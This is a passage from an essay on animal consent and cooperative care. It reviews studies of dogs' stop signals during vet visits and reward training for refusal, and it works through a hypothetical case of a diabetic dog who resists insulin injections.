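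Whether a dog completes an examination is also an ambiguous measure of success, because a dog that has learned it may leave will sometimes leave. A lower completion rate could mean that the training failed or that it made dogs more willing to refuse. A better trial would record how often each dog gave the stop signal, whether people stopped, and whether the dog then came back.

The one encouraging result was that the dogs the trainer thought had learned most showed larger drops in heart rate between visits, but this correlation was only just statistically significant. Those dogs may also have been calmer about handling to begin with.

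The other trial tested gradual practice with treats, but the dogs had no stop signal. In *Effect of a Standardized Four-Week Desensitization and Counter-Conditioning Training Program*, Stellato, Jajou and colleagues (2019) asked owners of fearful dogs to practise handling them at home twice a week and to visit the clinic weekly. During the later examination, the odds of a lowered, fearful posture were about 3.8 times higher for untrained dogs than for trained ones (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 16.3). Heart rate did not differ, and trained females licked their lips more, which can be a sign of stress.

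Even these mixed results may overstate the benefits of the training. The researchers excluded 12 dogs whose owners had not done enough of it, so they compared 15 trained dogs, whose owners were unusually diligent, with 22 untrained dogs.

Squair (2023) compared two ways for staff to handle dogs during visits. Fourteen dogs received care designed to reduce stress and encourage them to cooperate, and 14 received routine care. Physiological measures such as heart rate and cortisol did not differ significantly between the groups.

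Animals can learn to accept a needle without restraint. In *Blood Sampling in Göttingen Minipigs*, two pigs let a technician draw blood from the jugular vein after 21 days of reward training. The study doesn't show how many pet dogs would do the same if ordinary owners trained them.

### When food depends on agreeing

In the Vienna trial, stepping off the mat was supposed to end both the handling and the treats. A dog that stayed on may have been comfortable with the stethoscope, or it may have disliked it but wanted the food more. People also accept unpleasant work for pay, and their agreement still means something, but it means much less if they couldn't eat without the job.

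*The Science and Social Validity of Companion Animal Welfare* offers a measure of an animal's freedom, which counts the different things the animal can do to get what it needs and subtracts one. A dog that must sit for its dinner has zero degrees of freedom. If it could offer a paw instead, it would have one. This formula is useful for identifying a dog with no alternative, but it doesn't measure whether the dog could get dinner without doing anything. A dog that could earn its dinner with any of ten tricks would score nine, even if it had to perform one of them every night to eat.

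Rewarding an animal for refusing is a stronger safeguard. The same review describes a beluga whale that had begun to refuse tasks such as presenting her tail for a blood sample. Her trainer, Ramirez, let her touch a target at any time and earn a reward for that instead of doing the task. Her refusals fell from 38% to 2%. This was only one whale, and the drop would mean less if touching the target no longer counted as a refusal. Still, being rewarded for refusing evidently didn't make her stop cooperating.

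In an experiment, Rajaraman and colleagues let people with severe behaviour problems choose between joining a treatment session, spending time with things they liked without doing any work, and leaving. Participants overwhelmingly chose treatment.

Someone could try this with dogs by putting a bowl of the same treats across the room. If a dog left the bowl to rest its chin on a towel, that would be unusually good evidence of assent. Staying at the bowl would be harder to interpret, since pet dogs generally show no preference for working for food when they can get it without working, so a dog that stayed might not mind the handling at all.

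*Respect for Patient Autonomy in Veterinary Medicine* (Reyes-Illg, 2017) argues that reward training need not undermine an animal's choices if the treats come on top of a full diet, the animal has other ways to get them, and it is free to wander off. Making an animal hungry so that it will train is coercion.

She also warns that training can hide a lack of choice. A laboratory animal that has learned to offer its leg for a blood sample may be less frightened, but it has no choice if researchers will take the blood anyway. Similarly, a chin rest would give Moss no choice if Ruth clipped his nails whatever he did.

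Food can also work as a distraction. All 17 veterinarians interviewed for *In their own words* used treats, play, petting or praise during visits. Reyes-Illg thinks that a puppy too busy licking a treat to notice its vaccination assents as far as its understanding allows. By Pepper and Healey's conditions, it hardly assents at all, because it is unaware of the vaccination. Distraction may well be the kindest way to vaccinate a puppy, but it is justified by the distress it prevents rather than by the puppy's assent.

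### Guide dogs that disobey

Guide dog trainers teach dogs to refuse unsafe commands, and handlers are supposed to respect the refusal. If a blind handler says "forward" when a car is coming or the pavement ends in a drop, the dog should stay where it is. Trainers often call this intelligent disobedience, and they teach it by rewarding the dog for stopping at hazards even after a command to go on.

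The handler has one of Yeates's reasons to defer, since the dog knows more about the situation. Trained disobedience is therefore a good example of a person treating a dog's refusal as final without first knowing the reason for it. But the dog may be stopping only because it has learned to stop for cars. The rule exists mainly to keep the handler safe, and it gives the dog no say in whether to work.

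A handler could look for that separately by holding the harness open each morning and waiting to see whether the dog puts its head in. The test would be fair only if the dog also got breakfast and company when it stayed at home. Otherwise it might choose the harness to avoid being left alone.

### Letting a dog start something

Agreeing and refusing are both responses to someone else's proposal. A dog has more control if it can also start activities itself, particularly when nobody is home. Browning and Veit describe devices that let animals turn on a shower or a recording. Some saki monkeys that could turn on recordings often chose sounds the researchers hadn't expected them to like, including traffic.

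The computer scientist Ilyena Hirskyj-Douglas built her Labrador, Zack, a ball that started a video call to her when he moved it. Some of his calls seemed accidental, and even a deliberate nudge might have been play. Switching the calls off on some days would help to show what he wanted, because if he then lost interest in the ball, he had probably been moving it for the call. Unlike a soundboard, the ball works without a person interpreting what the dog meant, although someone still has to answer the call.

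Dogs may not want such devices. *Welfare Through Competence* reports that animals have often ignored, feared or destroyed new devices, and warns that designers can mistake their own enthusiasm for the animal's. A device may also distract from a larger problem. Littlewood and colleagues argue that enrichment can't justify keeping an animal in unsuitable conditions, and a video call would be a poor substitute for company if Moss hates his seven hours alone.

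Charlotte Blattner, Sue Donaldson and Ryan Wilcox studied animals' initiative on a larger scale in a 2020 ethnography of VINE, a Vermont sanctuary that tries to organise its community around what the animals do and decide. Its residents are mainly formerly farmed animals, such as cows, sheep and chickens, so the study did not test life with household dogs. A hen in a large flock can avoid a companion she dislikes far more easily than Moss can avoid Callum. Donaldson had also defended this kind of community for years before the study, so it is more useful as an example of what people can try than as a test of how well such communities work. An owner could borrow the sanctuary's general approach by watching where a dog goes and rearranging the house to suit.

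### A dog that resists a needed injection

Suppose that Moss develops diabetes and needs insulin twice a day. He pulls away whenever he sees the syringe.

Without insulin Moss will probably die, so Ruth can't treat his refusal as final. Reyes-Illg points out that an animal that doesn't understand a treatment can refuse an injection without refusing what the injection is for. Moss is objecting to the needle and has no view about insulin. Pepper and Healey would let Ruth go ahead for the same reason that Dan may have Hubert vaccinated. Yeates's approach also supports giving the injection, since Ruth and her vet know far more than Moss about what will happen if he doesn't get insulin.

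Moss's resistance still matters because he is the best judge of how the needle feels. Ruth can ask the vet whether a different needle or injection site would hurt less. She can also let Moss decide where to stand and which side to offer, much as a nurse may let a child pick an arm. These choices are small, but they are real if Ruth goes along with what he picks.

Ruth shouldn't use Moss's chin rest for his injections. *A Review on Mitigating Fear and Aggression in Dogs and Cats* advises against using a target like this when stopping is not an option, and recommends training the animal with rewards to accept restraint instead. If Ruth injected Moss after he had lifted his chin, he might stop trusting the signal for everything else. She could keep the chin rest for brushing, where she always stops when he lifts his head, and give the injections in another room after a particular word, so that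 he at least knows which kind of handling is coming.

Rehearsing 100 times for each painful procedure, as advised, would mean about two rehearsals a week for a yearly vaccination, but 200 a day for Moss, who needs two injections a day. Ruth can practise a few times with an empty, capped syringe, but she will have to begin the real injections before he is ready. Later, if the vet says the timing is flexible enough, she could give him some control over when the injection happens, though not whether it does, by putting the syringe down when he pulls away and trying again ten minutes later.

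She also shouldn't make breakfast depend on his agreement. A diabetic dog needs regular meals, and a hungry dog that holds still to get fed is not agreeing freely.

Reyes-Illg had to decide whether her own dog Howie's refusal was a reason to stop treatment. Surgeons had failed to remove all of his malignant tumour, and after three or four chemotherapy visits he refused to enter the hospital. She switched him to acupuncture and herbal treatment, which he tolerated well, and the cancer never returned. This doesn't show that the new treatment worked, since the surgery and earlier chemotherapy may have been enough. She could take his refusal seriously because he seemed healthy and the remaining chemotherapy was a precaution.

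Moss needs insulin now, and no other treatment is comparable. If he were very old, had other serious illnesses and fought every injection in terror, Ruth and her vet might reasonably decide that living longer was not worth the distress to him. Until then, she should inject him as gently as she can and not tell herself that he agreed to it.
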